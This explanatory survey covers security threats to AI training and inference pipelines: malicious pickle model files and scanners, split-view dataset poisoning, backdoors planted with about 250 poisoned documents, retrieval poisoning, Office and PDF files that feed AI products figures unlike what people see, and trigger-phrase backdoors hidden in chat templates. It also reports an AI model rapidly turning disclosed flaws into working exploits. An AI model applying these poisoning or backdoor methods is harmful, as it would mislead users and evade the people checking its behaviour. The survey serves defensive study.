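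Scanners that look for names miss some dangerous files and flag some harmless ones. An attacker can swap a well-known dangerous function for an obscure one that does the same job, and harmless models sometimes use functions on the scanners' lists. Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 popular models that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found that all were harmless. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of models that detect objects in images, and their files used an ordinary Python function called `getattr` to rebuild the model.

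A "safe" label can be wrong. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes malicious files in the Skops format that Hugging Face labelled "Safe" because none of its scanners supported that format. A "Not scanned" label would have been accurate and would have warned users to be careful.

Running the model avoids the problem with names, but a harmful file may do nothing during the test. ModelShield missed 37 of the 84 malicious files. Twenty-three of those ran but did nothing harmful, and most only printed a message, so ignoring them was arguably correct. Another four were built for Windows, and five needed packages that the test machine didn't have. An attacker could exploit this limit by writing code that waits for a certain date or kind of machine.

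Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, follows the pickle instructions step by step without carrying out the dangerous ones. It then gives a language model the relevant steps and asks whether they look like normal loading. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. The team assembled this benchmark itself and included two attacks it had invented, so DITTO may do worse on attacks nobody has thought of yet. An attacker might also add text to the file to mislead the language model.

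Even a low error rate creates a lot of work when malicious models are rare. The 41 malicious models were among 105,000 uploads to Hugging Face. A scanner that wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless uploads would raise about 730 false alarms, or 18 for each malicious model. At PickleScan's rate in the table, 6.3%, it would raise about 6,700, and people who see that many false alarms soon learn to ignore them.

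### How developers use flagged models

A warning on Hugging Face helps only if it affects what developers do. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, published in October, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for the names of the 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged in its database by January 2026.

| Where flagged models appeared | Count |
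|---|---|
| Flagged models named in at least one GitHub project | 3,757 (22.1%) |
| GitHub projects that named one | 5,040 |
| Places in the code | 21,313 |
| Software packages from projects that named one | 185 |
| Models that others had built by further training a flagged one | 419 |
| Public demo applications on Hugging Face | 1,239 |

Some of these uses are harmless. The most frequently named model is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests, and it accounts for 976 of the places in the code. The most common flagged model outside testing classifies text as positive or negative. It appeared in 449 projects, and other people had built 24 more models from it, only four of which had switched to safetensors.

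To see how developers handled the models, the team analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 projects. They replaced each flagged name with a marker and converted the code into graphs that show where a value goes and which conditions affect it. A search program then found the most common patterns. In the simplest, the developer passed the model's name straight to a loading function. In others, the name first went through a variable or another function, or the loading depended on a condition. None of the patterns included a check of the file's hash or origin. The conditions only dealt with practical matters, such as whether the program had already downloaded the model.

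Nguyen and colleagues also traced 554 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way that could trigger the reported problem, and judged 553 of them unsafe. In 272 cases, the loading function had no protection against harmful pickle files. In another 261, a safeguard existed, but the developer had turned it off or had not turned it on. The other 20 involved TensorFlow and Keras, two libraries whose model files can also contain operations that run code.

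The figure of 553 probably overstates the danger. The study counts a call to PyTorch's loading function as unsafe if the developer did not set `weights_only`, an option that restricts which functions a pickle file may call. But PyTorch has turned this option on by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025, so a call the study counts as unsafe may be protected if it runs on that version or later.

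Many of the flagged models may also be harmless. YOLO11, the flagged model with the most further-trained versions, belongs to the family that Qin and colleagues found behind most of Hugging Face's mistaken "unsafe" labels. ModelScan, Protect AI's open-source scanner, also flags the `getattr` function that those models use. The finding that developers hardly ever check what they load is more reliable. If an attacker replaced one of these models with a malicious version, little in the projects' own code would stop it.

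### What a program can check about its input

In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011) and *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2013), Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson and colleagues traced many of these problems to the design of file formats. Their approach, language-theoretic security (LangSec), treats all the valid inputs to a program as a language in the mathematical sense. The program should check that an input belongs to the language before using it, and reject it if it doesn't. How much this check can verify depends on how complex the language is.

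| Kind of input language | Example | Can a program always tell whether an input is valid? | Can a program always tell whether two parsers accept the same inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | A date or a postcode | Yes | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | Lists nested inside lists | Yes | Yes |
| General context-free | Nested structures that may have several readings | Yes | No |
| As powerful as a programming language | A file that can run any program | No | No |

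The first "No" in the bottom row follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any file would ever do something harmful. For any harmless program P, we could make a file that runs P and then deletes the user's documents. That file is harmful if and only if P stops, so the checker's answer would reveal whether P stops. Since no program can do this for every P, the perfect checker can't exist.

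The instructions in a pickle file run from beginning to end without loops, but one of them can call the Python function that runs any text as a program. Predicting what a pickle file will do is therefore as hard as predicting what a Python program will do.

A checker can still be safe if it's allowed to reject harmless files. PickleBall, a research tool that permits only the functions a particular kind of model should need, blocked all 84 malicious files in Ali and Case's comparison but refused to load 51 of the 252 harmless ones. No improvement to a scanner can completely remove this trade-off while the format lets files run arbitrary code. Safetensors largely avoids the problem because a short program can check that every position listed in the header lies inside the file.

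The last column of the table matters whenever a scanner and a loader read the same file. Qin and colleagues tried three scanners on seven malicious files packaged in ways that the machine learning libraries could open, and none of the scanners could scan any of them. DITTO uses the library's own loader to find the pickle data, so there is no second parser that could read the file differently.

LangSec is less useful for explaining the H.264 flaw, in which the number of slices was too large for a table. Its central advice would still have helped, because a decoder that checked the number before using it would have rejected the file. The advice is harder to follow with web data, because a training pipeline that rejected every damaged PDF would lose the many real documents that Common Crawl has truncated. Developers therefore write parsers that try to reconstruct the intended contents of broken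 files, which adds code that an attacker can exploit.

### Defences

The easiest defence is to accept fewer formats. FFmpeg's standard builds included the MagicYUV decoder, which few pipelines need, and JFrog recommends building FFmpeg without it if a team can't update immediately. A team that processes only common video formats could also leave out most of the other decoders, which would protect it from undiscovered flaws in them.

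Checking a file's extension isn't enough to limit which formats a pipeline accepts. A video file ending in .avi can contain MagicYUV or many other formats. Emails and zip archives can also contain files of other types. Unstructured automatically detected each attachment's type and chose a matching parser, so a pipeline meant to accept only emails also accepted attachments in every format Unstructured could read. The limit has to apply again to each file found inside another.

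Teams can also choose parsers written in languages such as Rust, which prevent most memory errors. In 2025, Google began using Skrifa, a font library written in Rust, in Chrome in place of the older FreeType. This approach removes most flaws like PixelSmash, but not the mistakes in Unstructured and Tika, which are written in Python and Java. Those languages already protect memory, and the mistakes were in what the code was written to do. Programmers can also switch off memory protection for parts of a program. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview found a memory error in one such part of a program that runs virtual machines.

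For models and datasets, the best choice is a format that holds only data. A team can set its pipeline to load models only from safetensors files and keep its own tables in Parquet. If a model exists only as a pickle file, the team can load it once on an isolated machine, save its weights as safetensors, and then use only the new file. These formats still need a parser, which can have memory errors. In 2024 Cisco's security researchers reported several in the code that read GGUF, another data-only model format. But developers can fix such errors without changing the format.

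Dangerzone, a free program from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, does a similar conversion for documents. It opens a suspicious document in a sandbox, turns each page into plain pixels, and then builds a new PDF from those pixels outside the sandbox. The new PDF has none of the original's scripts, fonts or forms, and the software that later reads it never opens the original. The original can still attack the first converter, so the method depends on the sandbox to contain that attack.

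The conversion also discards the document's stored text, so OCR has to recover it. Pipelines that already use OCR lose little. For a collection of millions of ordinary PDFs, such as RefinedGAW, OCR adds considerable processing. The method makes most sense for a company assistant that receives a few hundred uploads a day from outside the company.

### AI that finds flaws in parsers

Parsers are good targets for AI systems that look for security flaws, because much of the code is public and a checking tool can automatically confirm when a test file causes a memory error. Several hundred runs of Claude Mythos Preview on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found the H.264 flaw along with several others, three of which FFmpeg fixed in version 8.1. AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding flaws, says it found 28 security bugs in FFmpeg in one month.

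Repairs have not kept up. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from the current version of that page. Both sets of figures cover open-source software of all kinds.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws Anthropic had reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, fixed | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
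| Not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of open flaws tripled even though the share fixed doubled, because Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day over those months and developers fixed about three. Not all of the open reports are real flaws, and more than 3,000 of the 5,087 went to developers without an outside check. But security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, so most of the backlog is probably real.

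Volunteers maintain much of this software, including FFmpeg. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly. Jacobs's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* describes an earlier dispute, from October 2025, over a flaw that Google's AI tool found in FFmpeg's decoder for a 1990s video game. FFmpeg's developers complained about "CVE slop", a stream of automated reports that treat trivial bugs as emergencies.

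Their complaint about the workload is fair, but an unpopular format isn't necessarily a minor risk. The attacker chooses which format to send, so an obscure decoder works as well as a popular one if it comes with the standard build. MagicYUV was also little known. Maintainers could remove such decoders from the standard build, which would take less work than repairing them one at a time. People who find flaws can also help by sending repairs, as Anthropic did when FFmpeg publicly thanked it.

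Attackers can use similar models, and they can start from the published fix. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes tests in which Mythos Preview turned newly disclosed flaws into working attacks within hours, where this used to take weeks. This speed makes a cooldown on parser updates more dangerous than it used to be. Old copies of the software are also easy to miss. Clubic points out that Docker images and Python packages often contain their own copy of FFmpeg, which doesn't change when an administrator updates the main one.

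Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, because defenders can use these models to fix flaws before releasing new code, but they accept that attackers may have the advantage for a while. The long-run argument is reasonable for a parser with active developers, since each repair permanently removes a flaw that attackers could use. It is weaker for old software that nobody has time to repair, where AI mostly helps attackers by finding more flaws for them to use. With more than 4,000 reported flaws still open, the present looks more like the period when attackers have the advantage. A pipeline team can remove a decoder it doesn't need the same day, without waiting for volunteers to repair it.

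## Data that misleads the model without breaking any software

An attacker can also mislead a model with a file that runs no code and exploits no software flaw, so there is no bug to fix. The crawler downloads the file from the right address, the extractor returns the text its developers intended, and the model answers from that text.

### Content that changes before the download

Some training datasets contain links to data instead of the data. LAION-400M, for example, lists the web addresses of about 400 million images, with a caption for each. Everyone who uses the dataset downloads the images separately. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues pointed out that an address may lead to a different image by the time someone downloads it. They used the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this.

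The attacker's easiest method is to buy expired web domains and put new images at the old addresses. Researchers looked for expired domains in ten datasets and ranked the domains by how many images each dollar would buy. At 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or of a similar dataset, COYO-700M. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because its developers had taken nearly a year to collect it, and some domains had already expired.

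The researchers bought six domains from each dataset and recorded the requests they received, without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. To estimate the harm, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image-recognition model on it. The model mislabeled the targeted image in 60% of cases. The researchers also searched two datasets for signs that such an attack had already happened and found none.

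Attackers need a different method for Wikipedia, because volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly. But developers train on published snapshots of the site, and a bad edit made just before the software copies an article stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live page minutes later. At the time of the study, English Wikipedia started its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied articles in a fixed order, so the team could predict when the software would reach a particular article, usually to within about 30 minutes. Taking into account how quickly editors undo vandalism, they estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English articles. The median for other languages was 8.2%. The team made no edits to test this, and Wikipedia would probably block anyone who vandalised thousands of pages in a day.

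Six of the ten datasets now come with hashes of their images, and the program used for about three quarters of the downloads can now check them. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Carlini and colleagues also suggested that Wikipedia copy articles in random order, or hold each snapshot for a day and apply editors' corrections before publishing it. They estimated that editors would remove 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

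Developers who train on Common Crawl partly avoid split-view poisoning because the archive stores the pages themselves, so changing a page after the crawl doesn't change the stored copy. But the archive still contains whatever the site's owner was showing on the day of the crawl, and there is no earlier, trusted copy to compare it with.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Earlier research on poisoning usually assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger datasets harder to poison. For example, an attacker who needed 0.01% of the 108 million PDFs left after cleaning for Olmo 3 would have to control 10,800 documents.

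Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other organisations trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. At every size, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared in its input. In comparison, 250 documents would be about 0.0002% of Olmo 3's PDFs.

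The result doesn't show that 250 documents could make a leading model do anything an attacker wants. Leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters, and producing gibberish is simpler than a task such as writing code with a hidden flaw. The researchers also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. A real attacker would have to get them past the crawler and the cleaning tools, and a filter for poor-quality text might remove documents that contain gibberish. But Souly and colleagues also found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model, where datasets are smaller and often come from fewer suppliers.

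Misleading a retrieval system takes even fewer documents, because the system retrieves only a handful of passages for each question. *DenialRAG* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which one poisoned document produced a chosen wrong answer. *InceptionRAG* (2026) used two poisoned documents among ten retrieved and reports high success against every model it tested. Its documents lead the model to infer the false conclusion instead of giving it an instruction, which also helped them get past several defences.

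If retrieval software splits a document in the middle of the false text, a search is less likely to find that text. Experiments that don't split documents therefore overstate the danger. *Confundo* (2026) describes an attack designed to work despite splitting, so this protection is probably temporary.

### A budget with two totals

The attacks described so far put false statements where anyone could read them. A document can also give the model different content from what a person sees. Penghui Li of Nanyang Technological University calls this extraction divergence and studies it in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026).

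One of Li's examples is a budget spreadsheet. The cell for the total stores the number 1,000,000, but its number format ends in a comma, which tells Excel to divide by 1,000 before displaying the number:

1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000

A spreadsheet cell can store 1,000,000 but have a number format that displays it as $1,000. Most extractors ignore number formats, so the model receives 1,000,000. A manager might approve a budget after looking at the spreadsheet, and an AI system might then act on a figure a thousand times larger.

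The format is a standard Excel feature for showing figures in thousands, and the file contains no hidden text or instructions to the model. Comparing the extracted number with the stored one would not expose the problem, because they are the same. In one test, Claude Opus 5.5 checked the total against the individual items, and they added up because the extractor had ignored the format on those too.

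The stored number is sometimes correct. If a legitimate spreadsheet has the heading "in thousands", the budget really is a million dollars. An extractor that applied the number format but dropped the heading would mislead the model in the opposite direction. A reliable extractor has to preserve everything a reader would use to interpret the figure.

### What ten extractors add and leave out

An Office file is a ZIP archive of smaller files that hold the text, formatting and layout separately. To find out which parts ten widely used extractors read, Li searched the code of the underlying libraries for every place they could look for text, built test documents with a unique string in each place, and checked which strings the extractors returned.

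The tests found 31 kinds of location, which Li calls channels, where at least one extractor's output differed from what a person sees in the default view.

| File type | Channels that expose unseen text | Channels that drop visible text | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 10 | 1 | Exposes speaker notes, hidden slides and text outside the slide |
| Word | 4 | 8 | Exposes hidden text; drops headers, footers and footnotes |
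| Excel | 5 | 3 | Exposes hidden rows and sheets; drops text in charts |
| Total | 19 | 12 | |

Extractors also changed text they did pass on. Six of the seven that read spreadsheets returned 1,000,000 for the budget, while Apache Tika returned $1,000. Four of the five that read PowerPoint files put the text boxes on a test slide in the wrong order.

### Five attacks on eight products

Li turned these differences into five attacks and tried each ten times on four chat assistants and four coding agents in October 2026. Li counted an attempt as a success if the product gave the attacker's version without mentioning any discrepancy.

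| Attack | What a person sees | What an extractor may pass on | Success in 80 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | No security certification | A claim that the company has one | 65% |
| Omitted text | A footer limiting a pump to 80 psi | No pressure limit | 58% |
| Number format | $1,000 | 1,000,000 | 88% |
| Reordered slide | "Contractor indemnifies Client" | "Client indemnifies Contractor" | 50% |
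| Split word | "authorized" | "unauthorized" | 61% |

The reordered slide has three text boxes side by side, each higher than the one to its left by much less than a pixel, so a person sees a straight line. An extractor that sorts boxes by vertical position first reads them from right to left. Li also stored the boxes from right to left in the file, to mislead extractors that follow the file's order. The split-word attack hides the letters "un" in front of "authorized", and the extractor joins the two pieces into "unauthorized".

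Every product failed at least one attack on all ten attempts. Gemini failed all 50 of its attempts, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot each failed 80%, and ChatGPT failed 40%. Among the coding agents, GitHub Copilot CLI failed 86% and OpenAI's Codex 82%, but Claude Code failed only 24% and Google's Antigravity 22%. Claude Code and Antigravity often unpacked the Office file and inspected its parts, and Antigravity sometimes reported that a cell displayed one number and stored another.

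These percentages are weak evidence of how often a new malicious document would succeed, because Li repeated a small number of documents many times. The results for assistants and agents are also hard to compare, because Li asked the assistants only to summarise the file but gave the coding agents more specific tasks, such as finding the total on an invoice.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence that extraction is the cause. For every attack except the reordered slide, Li gave three models the text that the extractor markitdown produced. All three gave the attacker's answer every time. When Li instead gave them text from a clean version of the document, all three answered correctly every time.

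The choice of model can still matter if the model controls how the file is read. Notion, an application for writing and storing documents, lets users choose between models. All five attacks worked on two of the four models Li tested in Notion, but none worked on Grok 4.6, because it also processed an image of the page.

### Similar results in other studies

In *Beyond the Editing Canvas*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by starting from the Office file standard. They used a language model to search the standard for features that Office and an extractor might handle differently, then tested each candidate and confirmed 21. Four AI services that accept Office files returned information planted in the documents in 48% to 76% of trials. When the team removed that information, it appeared in none of 840 trials.

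In one example, a spreadsheet cell stores a formula and its last saved result. Excel recalculates the formula and shows 57,299. An extractor that can't calculate formulas passes on the saved result, which the attacker has set to 92,874.

Their tests also show that Tika's correct reading of Li's budget isn't a good reason to rely on it. When a format told Excel to display fixed text instead of the stored number, Tika and the other seven spreadsheet tools all passed on the number. Reading less of the file isn't a good solution either. The library python-docx exposed only one of the eight Word tricks in this study, but it dropped six kinds of visible text in Li's tests.

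Three Claude models of different sizes, which all received Office files through the same extraction software, were vulnerable to the same 16 of the 21 tricks. A company that upgrades its model but keeps its extraction software will therefore probably remain vulnerable to much the same tricks.

A PDF can also display one text to a reader and give a different one to the software that extracts it. The format can store the shape drawn for each character separately from the letter an extractor should return. It can also attach replacement text to a passage, a feature meant for accessibility, so that the page shows "SAFE" and some extractors return "FRAUD". Liu and Ming confirmed 25 such techniques, and each of the seven commercial services they tested was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of them.

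An earlier study, *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 ways of hiding or disguising text in Word, HTML and PDF files against five data loaders, the programs that bring documents into a retrieval system. The attacks worked in 74.4% of 357 scenarios, a higher rate than Li's 64% average. They also worked on six complete retrieval systems, including Google's NotebookLM.

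The 74.4% describes combinations of techniques and loaders, whereas Li's figure describes repeated attempts on finished products. The two studies also used different file types and tricks, so the difference between their figures doesn't mean products became safer between July 2025 and October 2026. Together the studies suggest the problem is widespread, but neither measures how often anyone exploits it.

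### Prism

Li's proposed defence, Prism, works out what text a person would see and gives the model only that. One part of Prism reads the Office file directly, collects the text, removes whatever the default view hides, applies the number formats and puts the pieces in order. The Office standard sets most of the rules for these steps, so Prism can follow them without rendering the page. This process takes about half a millisecond per document.

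The standard doesn't define the order in which a person reads boxes on a slide. In such cases, Prism opens the document in LibreOffice and in Apple's Quick Look, and a vision model reads both images. If the two readings agree, Prism uses that order. Otherwise, it marks the passage as ambiguous. This takes about 12 seconds per file. In Li's sample of real files, about 4% of spreadsheets, 21% of Word documents and 99% of presentations would need this check. The wait hardly matters to someone uploading a single file, but a training pipeline with a million presentations would need more than four months on one machine.

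Prism recovered the right text in all five attacks. Li then made 28 more malicious documents and tested three models on the extracted text. The models answered all 84 questions correctly when given Prism's text and incorrectly when given markitdown's. These documents used the same four mechanisms that Prism's direct reader was built to handle, so documents from an independent attacker would be a harder test. When used as a checking tool, Prism flagged only 5 of 193 ordinary files.

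The direct reader does not yet handle text in Excel charts or the text channels in PowerPoint. The standard does not define when text is too small for a person to read, and Li has not tested the full image-reading step on tiny text. Visible text on the page might also influence the vision model that reads it. Opening each file in LibreOffice adds another parser, so that step needs a sandbox.

Prism also assumes that the model should receive only what the default view shows. This is sensible when a person has approved a contract based on that view, but less helpful for a lecture, where the speaker notes may contain most of the explanation. An alternative would be to keep the notes but label them as not shown on the slide.

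### Altered templates around a sound model

A model's own files can also mislead it. A chat model takes in one long piece of text, so a small program called a chat template joins the user's messages to any standing instructions and marks where each begins. The GGUF format stores the template in the same file as the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to models' chat templates without changing the weights. If the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase, the altered template puts a hidden instruction ahead of everything else in the model's input, where it has a strong influence on the output. Otherwise the template behaves exactly like the original, so ordinary testing does not detect the change. When the trigger was present and the hidden instruction was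 to give subtly wrong answers, average accuracy across the tested models fell from 90% to 15%.

Hugging Face's security scans raised no warning about several altered models that the team uploaded and later removed. The templates contained only ordinary text operations, so the scanners had no dangerous code to find. A sandbox wouldn't stop the attack either, because the template can mislead the model without access to files or networks.

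Comparing the template with the one published by the model's original developer would expose the extra lines, but it would also flag the changes that many organisations make for good reasons. Fogel and colleagues suggest scanning for suspicious combinations of operations, but they accept that an attacker could disguise them. Human review may be practical, because in April 2026 Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates. Reviewers could read each template once and then read only new ones.

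Other files around a model can change its answers after it has written them. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) altered a wrapper script, which prepares the model's input and handles its output, and a settings file that the wrapper reads. The wrapper added text to an answer only if it contained a hidden marker and the settings file held matching values. Someone who inspected either file alone would therefore have trouble seeing what the two did together.

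The attack was tested on fifteen models, using harmless added text such as a banner. In the five main tests, the added text appeared in 91% to 100% of cases. When a signature covered the model but not the wrapper and settings, the attack still worked in 75% to 82% of cases. It's unclear why that kind of signing had any effect, since it doesn't check the altered files. Signing the complete bundle blocked the attack.

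The test setup makes the attack look easier than it would be in practice. The wrapper needs a secret key that isn't in the published files, so an attacker would also have to get that key into the victim's settings. The advice to sign every file is still sound, because a simpler malicious wrapper wouldn't need the key. Users also need to check who signed the files, since an attacker can sign a modified bundle too.

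### What a hash proves about data

Checking each image's hash stops split-view poisoning, but it also rejects harmless changes, such as a website resizing its pictures. Carlini and colleagues compared the original images from a 2018 dataset with what was at the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Checking hashes would therefore have discarded 62% of the images still available.

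Checking images with a perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of them in the dataset. But an attacker can design a poisoned image to have the same perceptual hash as the original, so this gives up most of the protection. Maintainers could avoid the problem by storing the images when they first collect the dataset, if they can afford the storage and have the legal right to share copies.

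As with packages, a matching hash proves only that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, not that its contents were true. Li's budget spreadsheet has a valid hash, and every copy that matches it will mislead an extractor in the same way. A Wikipedia snapshot that captured a false edit will also match its published hash.

Signing a dataset shows who approved it. As with software packages, the signature is only as good as the approval process behind it. A publisher that collects 100 million documents from the web can honestly sign the collection without having read any of them.

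In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance called *AI Data Security*. It recommends using hashes to detect changes, signing approved revisions and keeping records of where data came from. If a team later learns that a website supplied poisoned documents, good records let it find everything it took from that site and work out which models it trained on that data.

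### Removing hidden text and detecting poisoned documents

A pipeline can remove text that a reader would not see. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on retrieval systems, includes a cleaning step that removes hidden and off-screen parts of web pages. Another step deletes invisible characters and replaces some unusual characters with their standard forms. These steps require few resources and deal with the simplest tricks, such as an instruction placed outside the visible page.

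Filters that remove hidden text can't help when all the relevant text is visible. The budget spreadsheet and the slide with its text boxes in the wrong order contain no hidden text. The pump manual's footer is missing from the extracted text, and removing more text won't restore it. OpenDataLoader, a PDF extractor with built-in filters for hidden text, still let through text hidden by 11 of the 25 techniques that Liu and Ming tested.

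Rejecting every file with hidden content would be too strict. In the real files Li examined, 71% of presentations had speaker notes and 7% of Word documents contained hidden text. A company might reasonably reject hidden text in supplier invoices, where it has little legitimate use, but allow it in its employees' drafts.

Detectors look for poisoned documents already in a retrieval collection. *CleanBase* (2026) tested its detector on attacks such as documents written to produce a chosen answer to a particular question, and instructions to ignore earlier text. Li's documents contain no such instructions and can look like ordinary business records. A detector that reads only the extracted text cannot detect that a person saw $1,000, so good results on other kinds of poisoning wouldn't show that it can catch this kind.

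Another approach is to compare sources. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) has one AI agent turn each retrieved document into short factual claims, such as "coltsfoot supports sleep". For each claim, a separate agent then calculates the share of claims about the same subject in other documents that agree with it. Suppose a search returns ten documents that each make one claim about the same subject. Two are poisoned and agree with each other, and the other eight make the same true claim. Each false claim is supported by one of the nine other documents, or 11%, while each true claim is supported by seven, or 78%.

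The comparison works badly when few documents cover the subject. With one honest document and two poisoned ones, each false claim has 50% support and the true one has none. An attacker can choose such a subject. Many business questions also have only one proper source, such as a company's budget for next year. Anyone about to spend money based on an AI system's answer should check the figure against that document and, if the two differ, ask whoever prepared the document.

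## Schedulers, gateways and the operating system beneath the pipeline

A malicious package or PDF usually gives an attacker the rights of one program on one machine. How much further the attacker gets depends on the software beneath that program.

A scheduler divides a large job among many machines. A developer gives it a program, such as one that converts a million PDFs, and the scheduler starts copies wherever a processor is free. Because it is designed to run the code it receives, anyone who can submit a job can run a program on all the machines it manages. Workflow tools such as n8n and Kestra run a series of steps, such as extracting an email attachment and having a model summarise it. They carry the same risk as a scheduler, and because they store passwords for the services involved, they also carry the risk of a model gateway, which holds many keys.

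Most of this software runs in containers. A container bundles a program with the files and packages it needs, and the operating system restricts what the program can see, so it seems to have a machine to itself. But all the containers on a machine use the same kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. Code that takes over the kernel from inside one container controls every container on that machine.

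### Services left open to the internet

Ray is an open-source scheduler that AI teams use to run Python programs on a cluster, a group of machines that work together. Its job interface accepts programs without a password. This behaviour is listed as a vulnerability, CVE-2023-48022, but Ray's developers dispute the listing because they tell users to run Ray only in a strictly controlled network. They never released a direct fix, so users can't solve the problem by updating.

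Many users put Ray on the open internet anyway. In March 2024 the security company Oligo described a campaign, which it named ShadowRay, in which attackers sent their own jobs to such servers. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a campaign by different attackers, which Oligo discovered in November 2025 and which may have begun in September 2024. The attackers first identified servers that would run their jobs by sending out a tiny job that contacted an address they controlled. They then had Ray list the machines in each cluster and run a job on every one. They needed no other flaw to spread, because Ray is designed to send programs to machines.

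The jobs mined cryptocurrency, and some searched for cloud credentials. The attackers particularly wanted clusters with NVIDIA A100 chips, which cost $3 to $4 an hour to rent. When one of their programs failed, they corrected it using the error message in Ray's job log.

Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of its original research. The count includes some honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz say only that "a portion" of the servers were vulnerable or already compromised.

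Ray's developers have a point, since a scheduler has to run code to be useful. But without a password, a single mistake in the network settings gives strangers control of the whole cluster. A password would have stopped these attackers even on badly configured networks.

Keeping Ray off the internet doesn't fully protect it. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* describes CVE-2025-62593, which lets a malicious website or advertisement reach Ray on a developer's computer through the browser. The attacker changes the address behind the website's name, so the browser sends requests to Ray as if it were the website. Ray had a check to block browsers that looked for the word "Mozilla" in their identification, but it didn't reliably stop Firefox and Safari.

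Ray 2.52.0 fixed this flaw, which became public in November 2025. Attackers were still using it nine months later. On August 17, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have used, and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026) notes that companies may have trouble finding their copies of Ray, because it often arrives as a Python package inside an AI project rather than as a separate application.

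Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, has a safer default because it accepts connections only from the same machine. But someone who wants to use the model from another device can change one setting, and that opens it to the internet. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (2026) reports that nearly half of the servers offered tool calling, which lets a model run code or use other systems.

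### Ordinary flaws in n8n and LangChain

Other break-ins start with programming mistakes that have been common in web software for decades. In n8n, users can publish a web form that starts a workflow when a visitor submits it. CVE-2026-21858, which the security company Cyera discovered and named Ni8mare, allowed a visitor without an account to use certain forms to make n8n read a file from its own disk. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10.

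Ni8mare lets an attacker read files, which is serious because n8n's disk holds its user accounts and the secret it uses to confirm who is logged in. Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* explains that an attacker could use the flaw to become an administrator and then combine it with another flaw, CVE-2025-68613, to run code. Censys, which scans the internet, found 26,512 hosts with a version older than 1.121.0, which fixed Ni8mare. Some of them may not have been open to attack, since the flaw affects only certain workflows with forms.

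*LangDrained* (Tokarev, 2026) describes three flaws that Cyera found in LangChain and its companion LangGraph, a library for building AI agents. Cyera reported all three on December 3, 2025.

| Flaw | What an attacker could get | What the application had to do | Days until the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-67644 | Other users' conversations | Let users name the field to search by in a LangGraph SQLite database | 6 |
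| CVE-2025-68664 | Keys stored in environment variables | Save and reload data that an attacker could influence | 20 |
| CVE-2026-34070 | Settings files on the server, some containing credentials | Load a prompt template from an untrusted person | 113 |

The flaw that exposed conversations was an SQL injection. SQL is the language many databases use for queries. If a program builds a query by pasting in a user's text, the user can write text that changes what the query returns. LangGraph handled the values in a search safely but pasted the field names directly into the query. A user meant to see only their own conversations could therefore change the query to return everyone's.

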